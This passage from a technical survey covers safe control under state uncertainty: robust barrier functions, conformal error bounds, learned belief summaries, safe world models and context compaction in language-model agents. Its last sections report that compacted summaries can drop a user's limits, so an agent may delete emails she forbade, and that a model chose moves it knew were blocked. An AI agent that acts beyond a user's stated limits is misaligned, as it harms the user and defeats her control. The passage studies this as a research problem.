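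Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. With a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured angle, the Segway left the safe range under a standard filter but stayed within it under the robust one. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the angle. In that test, the robust filter assumed an error of at most 0.2. The largest error during its run was 0.201, slightly above the bound that the safety guarantee depends on, though the Segway stayed safe.

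*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) uses the tuned margin. Its guarantee covers the original safety limit if the estimation error is at most $\gamma_1/L_k$, where $L_k$ is how fast the command changes as the estimate changes. With larger errors it covers only an inflated set, which includes some states that the designer had called unsafe. In the example, $L_k$ is 0.5, so a four-metre error needs $\gamma_1=2$. With $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=1$, the formula guarantees a distance of 4.5 metres instead of five.

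*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that very large margins can make the commands fluctuate drastically when the estimate changes only slightly. Daş and colleagues therefore adjust the two parameters while the robot moves. At each step they sample possible states around the estimate and choose the parameters that minimise the inflation. They tested this on a tracked robot that located itself by camera and motion sensors, a method whose error grows between position fixes. They reported better overall performance than with earlier versions. Because the adjustment uses a sample of states, it may miss the worst one.

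### Results from 2026

Rober, Jia and How (2026) find in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that methods which evaluate safety at the estimated state tend to permit collisions as the error grows, while set-based methods become too cautious. Suppose an obstacle is almost straight ahead but may be slightly to the left or right. Steering right is correct only if the obstacle is on the left. A set-based filter needs one command that is safe in both cases, so it may stop a robot that could easily have gone round either side.

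Their drift-robust condition takes the worst case only for $\phi$, the part that does not depend on the command, and judges the command's effect at the estimate. The robot therefore commits to a side. If the true state is $x$, the condition guarantees only that

$$\phi(x)+\psi(x)u\ge\big(\psi(x)-\psi(\hat x)\big)u,$$

and the right-hand side is negative if the robot has picked the wrong side. After choosing a command, the filter can calculate how negative this term could be. If the command has enough slack to cover that, it is certified safe for every state within the error bound.

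A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that outputs the size of the margin. The network first learns to imitate the drift-robust filter. It then trains on simulated runs that penalise both safety violations and unnecessary interference, so it can shrink margins that are too wide. Each run uses a fixed offset between the true and estimated state, so the network trains on the kind of repeated error that makes a filter built for independent noise fail. This training prepares it less well for an estimate that suddenly jumps.

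Both versions avoided collisions in simulations of a simple vehicle and a quadrotor with 12 state variables, where the other robust methods either collided or were too cautious. Rober and colleagues also ran the learned version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which crossed an obstacle field despite position errors that caused collisions with a standard filter. The learned filter has no formal guarantee, so the hardware result supports the method only in similar conditions.

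Other recent methods use the estimator's covariance instead of a hard bound. If the estimate is roughly Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, then $h$ is also roughly Gaussian, with standard deviation

$$\sigma_h=\sqrt{\nabla h^{\top}\Sigma\,\nabla h},$$

where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of $h$. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) sets a margin of $\kappa\sigma_h$, with $\kappa$ chosen from the conditional value at risk. To keep the average of the worst 5% of cases safe, $\kappa$ is about 2.06. If the distance to the person has a standard deviation of two metres, the margin is 4.1 metres. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) makes the response to uncertainty stronger as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. It compares this with a filter that responds equally at every distance, which can be too cautious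 in some conditions and too aggressive when sensor noise is high.

These margins are reliable only if the covariance is accurate. A filter that treats 25 readings with the same systematic error as independent will compute too small a $\Sigma$, and therefore too small a margin. The covariance also comes from a single Gaussian, which fails in the earlier two-lane example.

A barrier function can instead be defined on the belief, for example as $h(b)=0.01-\Pr_b(\text{harmful state})$, which keeps the two lanes separate if the belief does. The filter then has to predict how the belief will change, which is harder when the noise depends on the state, because moving the robot also changes how informative its next reading will be. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) addresses this setting.

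### Getting an error bound from data

Several of these methods need a bound on the perception error, but such a bound is rarely available for a neural network. Conformal prediction estimates one from recorded data without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution.

1. Collect $n$ test runs in which the true positions are known.
2. For each run, record the largest distance between the true and estimated position.
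3. Choose a permitted miss rate $\beta$, and sort the $n$ errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take as the bound $q$ the error at place $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

If the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ runs is equally probable, then

$$\Pr(\text{largest error in the next run}\le q)\ge1-\beta.$$

The new run's error is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$.

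With 199 runs and $\beta=0.05$, the bound is the 190th smallest error. If that error is four metres, the vehicle can use $\varepsilon=4$ in the measurement-robust condition and drive at up to 8 metres per second at an estimated distance of 25 metres. For labels, the same procedure gives a set such as {vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian} instead of a single label, and the planner can check a path for each label in the set.

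Calibrating on the largest error in each run also accounts for errors that repeat. Calibrating a bound on separate frames does not establish how often the errors will stay within it for a whole run. 10,000 frames from ten drives may contain only ten independent examples of a bad camera angle.

One limit of the guarantee that matters for safety is that it holds only on average over situations. Suppose one run in a hundred includes a person in dark clothing at night. The bound could fail in all of those runs and hold in 96% of the others, and the overall rate would still be just over 95%. A designer can calibrate separately for pedestrians at night, but only with enough recorded examples. A 99% bound needs at least 99 runs in the group, and a 99.9% bound needs 999. With fewer, the formula requires an error larger than any recorded, so the method gives no finite bound.

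Deployment conditions also have to match the test conditions. For example, runs recorded in summer are not exchangeable with runs in snow. Changing the controller can also create a mismatch, because a vehicle that drives more slowly or keeps to the other side of the road detects people from different distances and angles. The designer then has to record new runs with the new controller, and the bound computed from them may change the controller's behaviour again.

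### Training perception on the errors that matter

A perception system can also learn to make its errors where they do least harm. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, start from a given controller and calculate the risk $\rho(s,\epsilon)$ of making perception error $\epsilon$ in state $s$. This is the conditional value at risk of all later costs, assuming that future errors follow a rough model of the perception system. They use it in two ways. Training minimises

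$$\mathcal L(s,\hat s)+\lambda\rho(s,\hat s-s),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary loss, $\hat s$ is the estimated state and $\lambda$ sets the weight on risk. And they collect more training data in states where an error would do the most damage, as measured by

$$w(s)=\max_{\epsilon}\rho(s,\epsilon)-\rho(s,0).$$

In one example, a motor has to keep a pendulum upright using camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians. If the system estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes the pendulum back towards upright. If it estimates zero, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2 radians, so ordinary training penalises them equally. Adding the risk term raised the average time to failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing those examples by $w$ raised the average from 152 to 500.

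The larger test was a simulated aircraft that had to spot other aircraft by camera and avoid them. The weight $w$ was low when a collision was seconds away, since detection could no longer prevent it, and highest when there was just enough time to act. In 1,000 encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision without evasive action, choosing the training images by risk reduced these near collisions by 33% compared with ordinary training. Adding the risk term brought the reduction to 37%. The risk term alone helped only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the choice of data.

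Corso and colleagues say that their method gives no safety guarantee and that the resulting systems need further testing. The method assumes that errors depend only on the present state, which rules out perception systems that filter over time and does not fit errors that persist between frames. In the test encounters, the aircraft flew in straight lines.

The aircraft study also assumes, more doubtfully, that false alarms reduce efficiency without affecting collision risk. In Tempe, Uber suppressed emergency braking for a second because it feared false alarms. If risk-weighted training makes a detector raise more alarms, the people who run the system may make it react less.

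Dean and colleagues started from the control side and reached a similar rule for collecting data. Their theory gives the largest perception error that the barrier condition can tolerate in each state, and the system needs more training examples where this tolerance is small. Where the tolerance is half as large, the system needs at least four times as many examples nearby.

### Slowing down, looking again and asking for help

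Every method that widens a margin can eventually stop the machine. In the speed example, the limit at an estimated distance of 25 metres is $0.5(20-\varepsilon)$, which reaches zero when the error bound $\varepsilon$ is 20 metres. The vehicle gets stuck if the error keeps growing until the next position fix and the vehicle has to move to get one.

Besides driving on or stopping for good, a planner can slow down early, which is often the most useful choice. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes 29 metres from 20 m/s and 7 metres from 10 m/s. A slower vehicle also gets more sensor readings before it has to commit to an action. In Tempe, the software detected something near the vehicle's path for more than four seconds but kept changing its classification. A planner that treated the changing labels as a sign of uncertainty could have slowed down during that time, without deciding whether the object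 was a bicycle or a vehicle.

Taking another reading helps only if it can differ from the first. For the person in dark clothing, another frame from the same camera leaves $p$ at 0.016. A "nothing" reading from a second sensor with the same error rates but independent errors would lower $p$ to 0.005 and allow the vehicle to drive. Changing the viewpoint can do the same if glare or a parked van causes the error.

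Asking a person for help takes time, and the person may not be paying attention. In the simulation, Volvo's collision warning, which Uber had switched off, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's own alert. The operator had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before impact. A planner that relies on her has to account for the chance that she does not respond, and keep enough distance to stop without her. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each vehicle, added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and limited the speed to 25 mph.

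## Summaries learned by recurrent networks and world models

A designer who uses a grid, a particle set or a Gaussian fixes the form of the summary in advance. With a neural network, the designer chooses only the summary's size and a training target, and the network learns what to store. This approach does not need a correct model of the world, but the stored numbers do not show which hazards the network can still tell apart.

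### What the training target preserves

A recurrent network stores a vector $z_t$ and updates it after each action and observation:

$$z_{t+1}=f(z_t,a_t,o_{t+1}).$$

The vector $z_t$ is the same length after ten steps as after ten thousand. A policy maps it to an action. A world model also learns to predict what follows from $z_t$ and a possible action, so a planner can compare predicted futures or a policy can train on them.

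Training adjusts $f$ to reduce some error, and a detail of the history tends to survive only if storing it helps to do that.

| Training target | What tends to survive | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Facts that often change which action earns most | Harm outside the reward, rare events, facts that pay off much later |
| Reward and value | Facts that predict future reward | Harm outside the reward |
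| Next observation | Whatever fills many pixels | Small or rare objects |
| Next vector | Whatever the vector already holds | Everything else |

The last target is not enough alone, because a vector that is always zero predicts its own next value perfectly. Designers therefore combine it with reward prediction, and these two targets are the two conditions for an information state.

Training a network to predict images can favor storing details of the advertising screen over storing whether a person is present. Suppose the camera at the blind crossing produces 10,000 pixels, of which the screen fills 2,000 and a person fills 20. If the network does not store which picture comes next, its squared error on the screen might average 0.1 per pixel, or 200 per frame. If a person is present in 2% of frames, leaving the person out adds at most $20\times0.02=0.4$ to the average error per frame. Reducing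 the screen error by 1% lowers the total by 2 per frame, at least five times as much as including the person would. A screen with a regular cycle is a worse distraction than random flicker because the network can keep reducing its error by learning the cycle.

Wang and colleagues cite evidence for this effect in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*. One study they cover, *Policy-shaped Prediction*, found that highly predictable visual distractions persistently affected leading agents with world models.

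Training on return removes the incentive to store the screen, but it can also remove the incentive to store the hazard. As in the earlier examples, a rare hazard barely changes the average reward, and ordinary variation between runs can easily hide the difference. If the designer counts the harm separately from reward, as in the occupied-room example, the harm does not affect the return at all.

### Using true states in training

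The true state is available in a simulator, so it can provide a more direct training signal. *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents Believer, a three-phase method that uses true states only during training.

1. **Learn a short code for the state.** One network encodes the true state $s$ as $u_s$, and another encodes the observation $o$ as $u_o$. A third network uses both codes and the action to predict the reward and the next codes.
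2. **Learn a belief over codes.** A recurrent network reads the history. A generative model then turns random numbers and the encoded history into samples of what $u_s$ might be, and a set of these samples serves as the belief.
3. **Learn a policy.** A standard reinforcement learning method trains a policy that reads the current observation and the samples.

The first phase minimises

$$\lambda_r(r-\hat r)^2+\lambda_s\lVert u_{s'}-\hat u_{s'}\rVert^2+\lambda_o\lVert u_{o'}-\hat u_{o'}\rVert^2+\lambda_{KL}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\phi(s)\,\|\,N(0,1)\big),$$

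where hats mark predictions, primes mark the next step and $\phi(s)$ is the distribution from which the network draws $u_s$. The last term penalises information in the code for the state but not in the code for the observation. Anything the agent can already see therefore moves into $u_o$, and $u_s$ keeps only what is relevant to reward and hidden.

The main test, Sphinx, is a small grid world with three boxes, one of which contains a reward of 1. The agent can ask a sphinx which box is right, but asking reduces its reward by 0.2 and the answer is visible for only one step. Asking and remembering earns 0.8, while guessing earns 0.33 on average. An agent that learns from reward alone loses reward by asking long before it has learned to use the answer, and it often stops asking. If the agent is trained to predict true states, the answer immediately improves its prediction of the current state.

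When asking carried no penalty, all the methods learned to ask. With a penalty of 0.3, only Believer did, although asking was still worth 0.7. Believer also performed best across all five test environments, with five training runs in each. In one environment, a border of randomly flashing colours surrounded the grid.

The experiments also show how a summary can omit the critical fact while preserving almost everything else. When Wang and colleagues skipped the first phase and trained the belief model on whole images of the state, this variant failed in Sphinx. They note that a model can reconstruct most pixels perfectly without identifying which box is right.

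Believer's encoding is designed to discard information irrelevant to future reward, so a designer who measures harm separately from reward would have to train the first phase to predict harm too. The initial data also came from an agent acting at random, which may never reach the dangerous states that a skilled agent meets. The experiments reduced this problem by continuing to train the belief model on data from the policy as it improved.

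### Learning the belief update

Believer learns to infer a belief from the history. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2024) presents the Wasserstein Belief Updater, which instead learns to imitate Bayes' rule one step at a time. It also needs true states during training, and it trains three parts in turn.

The first part is a compact model of the world, with its own hidden states, transitions, rewards and observations. The second is a belief updater, a network that updates a vector $\beta_t$ after each action and observation. Another network converts $\beta_t$ into a probability distribution, which can have several peaks, over the compact model's hidden states. The third part is a policy that reads $\beta_t$. Learning the policy does not change the belief updater, so reward affects the summary only through the compact model and the data that the policy collects.

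The theory measures the updater's error by Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving probability from one distribution to match another. This is hard to minimise directly, so training uses

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{learned belief}\,\|\,\text{exact update in the compact model}\big),$$

which requires samples only from the learned belief. The order matters for safety. Of the two KL divergences calculated earlier for a belief that rules out a person, this is the one that was only 0.0064, not the infinite one. The chosen order mainly penalises a belief for including states that are impossible, and does little to stop it from losing a rare one.

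The method comes with a guarantee about return. If the policy reads the learned belief in both the real world and the compact model, its values in the two differ on average by at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L$ is a weighted sum of the errors in the model and the belief update. Take rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and perfect reward predictions. If the two transition errors, the observation error and the belief error are each 0.01, the bound is 15.4 out of a possible 20. Like the earlier bounds, it explains why reducing the errors helps but says little about a particular agent.

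A second theorem states that histories with similar learned beliefs have similar optimal values. Its error term contains

$$\frac{1}{H(h_1)}+\frac{1}{H(h_2)},$$

where $H(h)$ is how often history $h$ occurs under an optimal policy. A history with a frequency of one in 10,000 therefore multiplies the errors by at least 10,000. The guarantee is weakest for rare histories, and it covers harm only if the reward does.

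Avalos and colleagues compared the method with a standard recurrent agent and with DVRL, an earlier method that learns beliefs with a particle filter. They trained each method five times per task. In a card game where the agent had to name the suit of a card from eight steps earlier, only the new method learned to remember earlier cards. It also got the highest reward in a version of Space Invaders that hid which way the aliens were moving. In a pole-balancing task that hid only velocities, the standard agent learned faster, but the new method eventually caught up. The researchers did not measure safety separately from reward in any of these tasks.

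### Giving the policy a measure of uncertainty

A recurrent vector may store evidence without making clear how reliable that evidence is. RWKV is a recurrent architecture that processes long sequences with a fixed-size memory. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) proposes reading a mean $\mu_t$ and a covariance $\Sigma_t$ from this memory and giving both to the policy.

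The pilot tests a simplified version of this idea, without a full RWKV network. A hidden label is either −1 or +1, and each observation is the label plus noise. The amount of noise is also hidden and changes between episodes. The agent can wait for another observation, with a reward of −0.05, or guess the label, with a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Results are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations where shown.

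| Policy input | All training noise levels | Hardest training noise | Noise above the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 0.909 | 0.809 | 0.630 |
| Ordinary recurrent summary | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.820 ± 0.021 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
| Mean and uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.822 ± 0.030 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

The gains over the ordinary summary are smaller than the variation between runs. Xiao calls the result intentionally modest and does not claim a general advantage. The task is also a weak test of memory, since an agent without memory averages only 0.015 below the best agent. It also suits this kind of summary, because a running mean and spread capture most of the useful evidence. If an obstacle could be in either of two lanes, a policy that received only a mean and a covariance would face the same problem as a Kalman filter.

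### Detecting merged histories

Recurrent networks and world models try to learn a good summary of the history. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) offers a way to test whether a summary has merged histories that should stay separate. The test compares two value estimates from temporal-difference learning, a standard method with a setting $\lambda$ that controls how much each estimate relies on rewards actually received versus stored value estimates.

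Suppose a robot sees a green or red light with equal probability, then enters a corridor that looks the same in both cases. At the end it gets a reward of 10 if the light was green and nothing if it was red. Its summary holds only what it sees now.

- With $\lambda=0$, the value of each light is the stored value of the corridor, which is 5.
- With $\lambda=1$, the value of each light is the average reward that actually followed, which is 10 for green and 0 for red.

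The estimates disagree by 5 at each light because the summary merges two different histories in the corridor. If the robot remembers the light, both methods give 10 and 0.

The paper proves that the discrepancy is zero when the agent sees the full state, and almost always non-zero for a broad class of partially observable problems. In a small experiment, adjusting a memory function to reduce the discrepancy made the problem easier to solve. Unlike Believer and the Wasserstein Belief Updater, the test doesn't need access to hidden states.

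The test can still miss a safety problem. If both lights lead to the same reward but red also means someone is in the room ahead, the two reward estimates match. A designer could run the same comparison on estimates of future safety cost, but an average would still hide rare cases. If the red light appeared once in 10,000 runs and training weighted each light by its frequency, the average squared discrepancy in the reward example would fall from 25 to about 0.01.

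### Task sufficiency and safety sufficiency

In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish summaries that are sufficient for the task from those sufficient for safety. The delivery robot's position-only summary was sufficient only for the task. They warn that a feature removed because it doesn't affect reward may still affect safety cost.

They suggest looking for "decision-critical" errors. A tester changes the model or its internal state and checks whether this alters which plans are permitted, how they rank or which action the agent chooses. Like Poupart and Boutilier's approach, this measures an error by its effect on the decision rather than by its size. But the tester needs a reference model or a true outcome for comparison. If the summary has lost the information about a hazard, perturbing what remains may not reveal the problem.

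The survey draws on 163 works and separates four levels of evidence: predictions, plans, executed behaviour and sustained operation. Many studies run agents in simulation and count violations, but few trace an error from the internal state through the plan and action to a harmful result. For example, the studies of long-term memory that the survey cites neither establish that deployed world models act on outdated beliefs nor measure how often this causes harm. Collision counts alone therefore cannot show that compression caused a collision, or that the summary contained every hazard when no collision occurred.

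### World models that predict safety cost

One remedy is to make safety cost a separate training target. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) does this for Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined futures. Its world model predicts observations, rewards and costs from the same internal state, and the agent estimates future reward and future cost separately.

One version plans while the agent is running:

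1. Generate many possible action sequences and use the world model to predict their rewards and costs.
2. Scale the predicted cost of each short sequence up to a full episode, and keep the sequences below the cost limit.
3. If enough sequences remain, prefer those with the highest reward. Otherwise, prefer those with the lowest cost.
4. Generate new sequences around the best ones, repeat several times, then carry out the first action of a sequence from the final round.

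If a 15-step sequence has a predicted cost of 0.3 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the scaled cost is 20. This assumes that the rest of the episode will resemble the next 15 steps. Two other versions also subtract a weighted estimate of long-term cost from the reward. One of them trains a policy in imagination so that it can act without planning at every step.

Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on various tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator, with either images or a short list of measurements as input. They also report better results than competing methods both with and without world models. Training the network to predict cost encourages it to store information about hazards that do not affect reward, but the cost error is only one of several training terms. A hazard that rarely produces a recorded cost can still have little influence on the summary.

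Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, add privileged information, meaning information that is available in training but not in use. They train one world model on ordinary observations and another on the simulator's true state. A third representation, $s^*$, combines both sources. Training pulls the ordinary representation $s^-$ towards it by minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s^*\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(s^-)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(s^*)\,\|\,s^-\big),$$

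where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that this term does not change the representation inside it. The predictors of reward and cost, and the long-term value estimates, also use privileged information. In use, only the ordinary world model and the policy remain.

In both terms, the better-informed representation comes first, so the loss is large if it indicates a person and the ordinary representation gives that possibility almost no probability. The Wasserstein Belief Updater's loss has the opposite order. The order used here is safer for rare hazards, provided they appear in training. However, the first term also pulls $s^*$ towards $s^-$, which could weaken the signal.

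Huang and colleagues report that PIGDreamer beat existing safe-learning methods on safety and performance in two sets of simulated tasks, Safety-Gymnasium and Guard. They report a 136% improvement in performance, which does not measure how much safety cost fell, with 28% more training time. Privileged targets do not always help. In Xiao's pilot, they reduced the return under unfamiliar noise from 0.650 to 0.634.

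The paper's theorem provides less support than the experiments. It proves that the best value is at least as high when calculated from true states. At the crossing with $p=0.02$, a vehicle that could see the state would earn 9.8 on average, while one that must decide immediately without seeing it can earn at most 0. The inequality is correct, but the policy in use cannot see the state. The paper also concludes that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. It reaches this conclusion by applying the same maximising equation to cost, which compares the highest costs any policy could incur, not the cost of the agent's own policy.

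### Predicting violations without a belief

The risk-gating controller of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, uses a much narrower summary. In the insulin task, it consists of the last 24 minutes of observations and actions and a running estimate of how much earlier insulin is still active.

They also tested the controller on two simulated navigation tasks. In this table, "belief planner" is the paper's POMDP baseline, and PPO is a standard learning method with no safety constraint. The next three rows are constrained methods.

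| Method | Goal task: reward | Goal task: cost | Circle task: reward | Circle task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.37 | 109.87 | 25.15 | 278.48 |
| PPO-Lag | 8.14 | 90.27 | 23.11 | 264.59 |
| CPO | −0.12 | 25.67 | 4.23 | 61.26 |
| PCPO | −0.73 | 5.67 | 3.13 | 51.65 |
| Belief planner | −0.71 | 101.50 | 9.53 | 237.23 |
| Risk gating | 5.39 | 36.93 | 10.86 | 106.47 |

Risk gating had the highest ratio of reward to cost on both tasks, but it did not have the lowest cost, and it exceeded the benchmark's usual safety limit of 25 on both. The paper normalises costs by dividing them by this limit. Risk gating's cost was 48% over the limit on the first task and more than four times the limit on the second. Only PCPO met the limit on the first task, and it earned a negative reward there. No method met the limit on the second task.

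The insulin results also seem less decisive when compared with simpler baselines. Adults spent 82.0% of the time in the target range with risk gating and 80.4% with PID, a classical feedback controller, and results varied widely among the ten virtual patients. Adults had low blood sugar 4.2% of the time with risk gating, compared with 9.7% with PID. Two learned controllers did better on this measure, at 1.9%. Adolescents still had low blood sugar 11.2% of the time with risk gating, or about 38 hours in two weeks.

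### When there are few violations to learn from

A risk predictor trained on few violations can miss the same hazards as the summary it replaces, because its training examples can omit a rare hazard just as a particle set can. Even if the hazard appears once in 10,000 examples, a predictor that always outputs zero is right 99.99% of the time. The gating formula can make such a miss worse. When the predicted risk is close to zero, the formula relies on the most optimistic value estimate, so an unrecognised hazard also removes the caution that disagreement among the estimates could have provided.

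The paper's theory largely assumes that this problem does not arise. It requires the predicted risk to be close to the true risk in every situation and for every action at once. The proof illustrates this with the same kind of sampling bound that Poupart and colleagues used for particles. For one situation and one action, keeping the error below 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 examples, and keeping it below 0.0001 takes about 184 million.

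The predictor's reported accuracy is inconclusive because the test event was common. During the final two days of the insulin test, predicted risk was above the controller's limit for allowed actions at 47.6% of steps, and risk calculated afterwards from the actual glucose response was above it at 49.3%. The two were on the same side of the limit at 98.1% of steps. Based on these figures, predicted risk was below the limit and the later calculated risk above it in about 94% of the disagreements. The errors were small on average, but the comparison used the controller's own definition of risk, not an independent medical judgement.

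The predictor can learn from graded warnings as well as actual violations, and Liu and colleagues allow training labels that measure severity. This works well for blood sugar, which usually falls for some time before it becomes dangerously low. It helps less when danger comes with little warning, as when a person steps out from behind a van.

A simulator can also label hazardous states that did not lead to harm. In 10,000 approaches to the crossing with $p=0.02$, about 200 involve a person. A vehicle that drives after one "nothing" reading would have about 60 collisions to learn from, and a more careful vehicle would have fewer. PIGDreamer's privileged training can use all 200 cases, but only if the simulator includes people.

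For known hazards, a designer can add fixed rules that do not depend on examples. The insulin controller includes rules that withhold insulin when glucose is clearly low or falling, and a rule-based teacher chose its actions early in training. These protections are sensible, but they make it harder to tell how much of the controller's safety came from the learned risk predictor.

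## Text summaries in language-model agents

The vector inside a recurrent network is hard to inspect, but agents built on language models usually keep their summaries as ordinary text, so a person can check whether a particular rule or hazard is still there. Several studies from 2026 did this and found that summaries often kept what the agent needed to continue its task and left out the user's limits on how to do it.

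### The context and its replacement

A language model has no memory from one call to the next. At each step, the software around it, called the scaffold, sends it the session so far: its instructions, the user's messages, its own reasoning and actions, and the output of any tools. This text, called the context, is the agent's history of actions and observations. If the agent is tidying a mailbox or repairing a program, the hidden state includes the emails it hasn't opened or the bugs it hasn't found.

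A model accepts only a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The limit was between about 128,000 and a million for most models in these studies. As a session approaches it, the scaffold has to free some space, usually by compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the default method:

1. The context reaches a set length, typically 90–95% of the limit.
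2. The scaffold asks the model to summarise what it has done, what it is working on, what comes next and which of the user's constraints should persist.
3. The scaffold starts a new context with the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions), the summary and a request to continue. The user's earlier messages are missing unless the summary repeats them.

From then on, the agent depends on the summary much as a planner depends on a compressed belief. It can't distinguish between histories that led to the same summary. It also writes its next summary from this one, so an omission carries over.

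### Where the comparison with a belief breaks down

Unlike a belief, a sentence such as "the fault is probably in the parser" contains no probability that Bayes' rule could update. The model has to judge how much weight to give the next test result, and its next summary may drop the word "probably". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found such errors when they analysed failures after compaction in *CompAct-Bench*. Agents were more likely to stop too early if the summary presented tentative evidence as settled.

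Instructions pose a different problem from facts about the environment. Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and tells it not to delete any until she agrees. The emails are part of the hidden state, and the agent can read them again. Her instruction helps define which actions are allowed, as a safety cost or a list of forbidden states does in a POMDP.

A conventional planner stores those definitions separately, so compressing the belief leaves them intact. A language-model agent reads them in the same text as everything else, and compaction can delete them along with old tool output. The agent may then have an accurate record of what is in the mailbox and still do what the user forbade. As with the delivery robot that kept only its position, a summary can retain enough information to complete the task but not enough to do it safely.

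One could instead treat the user's wishes as a hidden variable and her instruction as evidence about it. The agent would still have to keep that evidence, because it could not learn whether she had agreed by reading more emails.

### Acting only on a written belief

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner et al., 2025) studies agents that choose every action from a written belief. The scaffold calls the model twice at each step. In the first call, the model reads the task instructions, its old belief, its last action and the result, and writes a new belief. In the second, it reads only the instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action.

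The first experiments used three existing models in five environments, including Wordle, Mastermind and a customer-service dialogue. When agents kept only their written beliefs instead of the whole history, success rates fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By step 20, the beliefs were on average 21%, 27% and 52% as long as the full histories, respectively. Agents that wrote beliefs but also kept the history generally did better, so the drop came mainly from the lost information rather than from having to write beliefs.

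Mistakes were most common in Wordle and Mastermind, where updating the belief takes careful deduction. Some beliefs wrongly ruled out codes with repeated characters, and others included past moves that had never happened. An agent with the full history can find such a mistake by rereading, but one with only the belief has to wait for a result that contradicts it, and by then it may have wasted too many turns.

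Lidayan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and rewarded it for the quality of its beliefs as well as for success. In a game of guessing a three-character code, a belief scored 1 if it listed exactly the characters still possible at each position, and 0 otherwise. This score checks the support at each position. The agent trained with belief scores averaged 9.0 wrong guesses, compared with 10.8 without them and 9.7 for a trained agent with the full history. Its longest context was about 800 tokens, versus 2,050 for the full-history agent.

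Few real tasks have such an answer key. In a coding test, the agent had to question a simulated user and then write a Python function. Here the grade for a new belief depended on how well the model could reconstruct the user's latest reply from it, given the old belief and the model's last question.

| Trained agent | Tests passed | Longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51.9% | 1,408 tokens |
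| Written belief | 45.5% | 420 tokens |
| Written belief with grading | 47.9% | 601 tokens |

The gain from grading is 2.4 percentage points, only slightly more than the statistical uncertainty over five training runs. The grade is also higher when the belief covers what the user just said, whether or not it matters later.

Another method penalised the longest belief in each run for every token above a threshold. In a question-answering test, this more than halved the length of the longest beliefs with little loss of accuracy. The penalty could also discourage a model from keeping a rule that has no effect on its reward. The experiments couldn't test this, because the agent received the full task instructions at every step.

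### Giving an agent an explicit belief

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (September 2026), Kumar, Kumar and colleagues tested whether agents make better decisions when they can consult an accurate belief that they did not have to write themselves. They used three text-based games, including ALFWorld, in which the agent does household chores and has to find objects in cupboards, drawers and appliances.

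A separate program kept a probability for each place where an object might be. It started with equal probabilities and ruled out places as the agent searched them. The agent could ask the program for a list of an object's possible locations, ranked by probability.

All the agents improved when they could consult this belief and a second tool that checked whether an action was valid. To measure the belief's own contribution, the researchers compared it with a plain record of what the agent had already seen. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, consistently did better with the belief. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained little in the two games it had nearly mastered and much more in the third.

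The comparison with plain memory does not isolate the value of representing uncertainty, because the belief also contained knowledge that the agent lacked. In one task, the agent needed an egg that was in the rubbish bin. Without the belief, Sonnet used up its actions searching many places, including some where the game never puts eggs. The belief excluded those places from the start because the researchers had built the game's rules into it.

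Another experiment was more informative about the effect of probabilities. The researchers made some hiding places much more likely than others, then gave some agents the probabilities and others only the support, an unordered list of possible places. Both groups solved about the same number of tasks, but agents with the probabilities needed fewer steps.

Kumar and colleagues built these beliefs by hand for each game, so their results show that language models can use a good belief, but not that they can produce one.

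### Acting against a belief

A correct belief is useful only if the agent acts on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied one model, gpt-oss-20b, in a small grid world where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole map, so any failure came from how it used the information. The researchers separately asked it what it knew about its surroundings. In three cases they describe, it correctly answered that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way.

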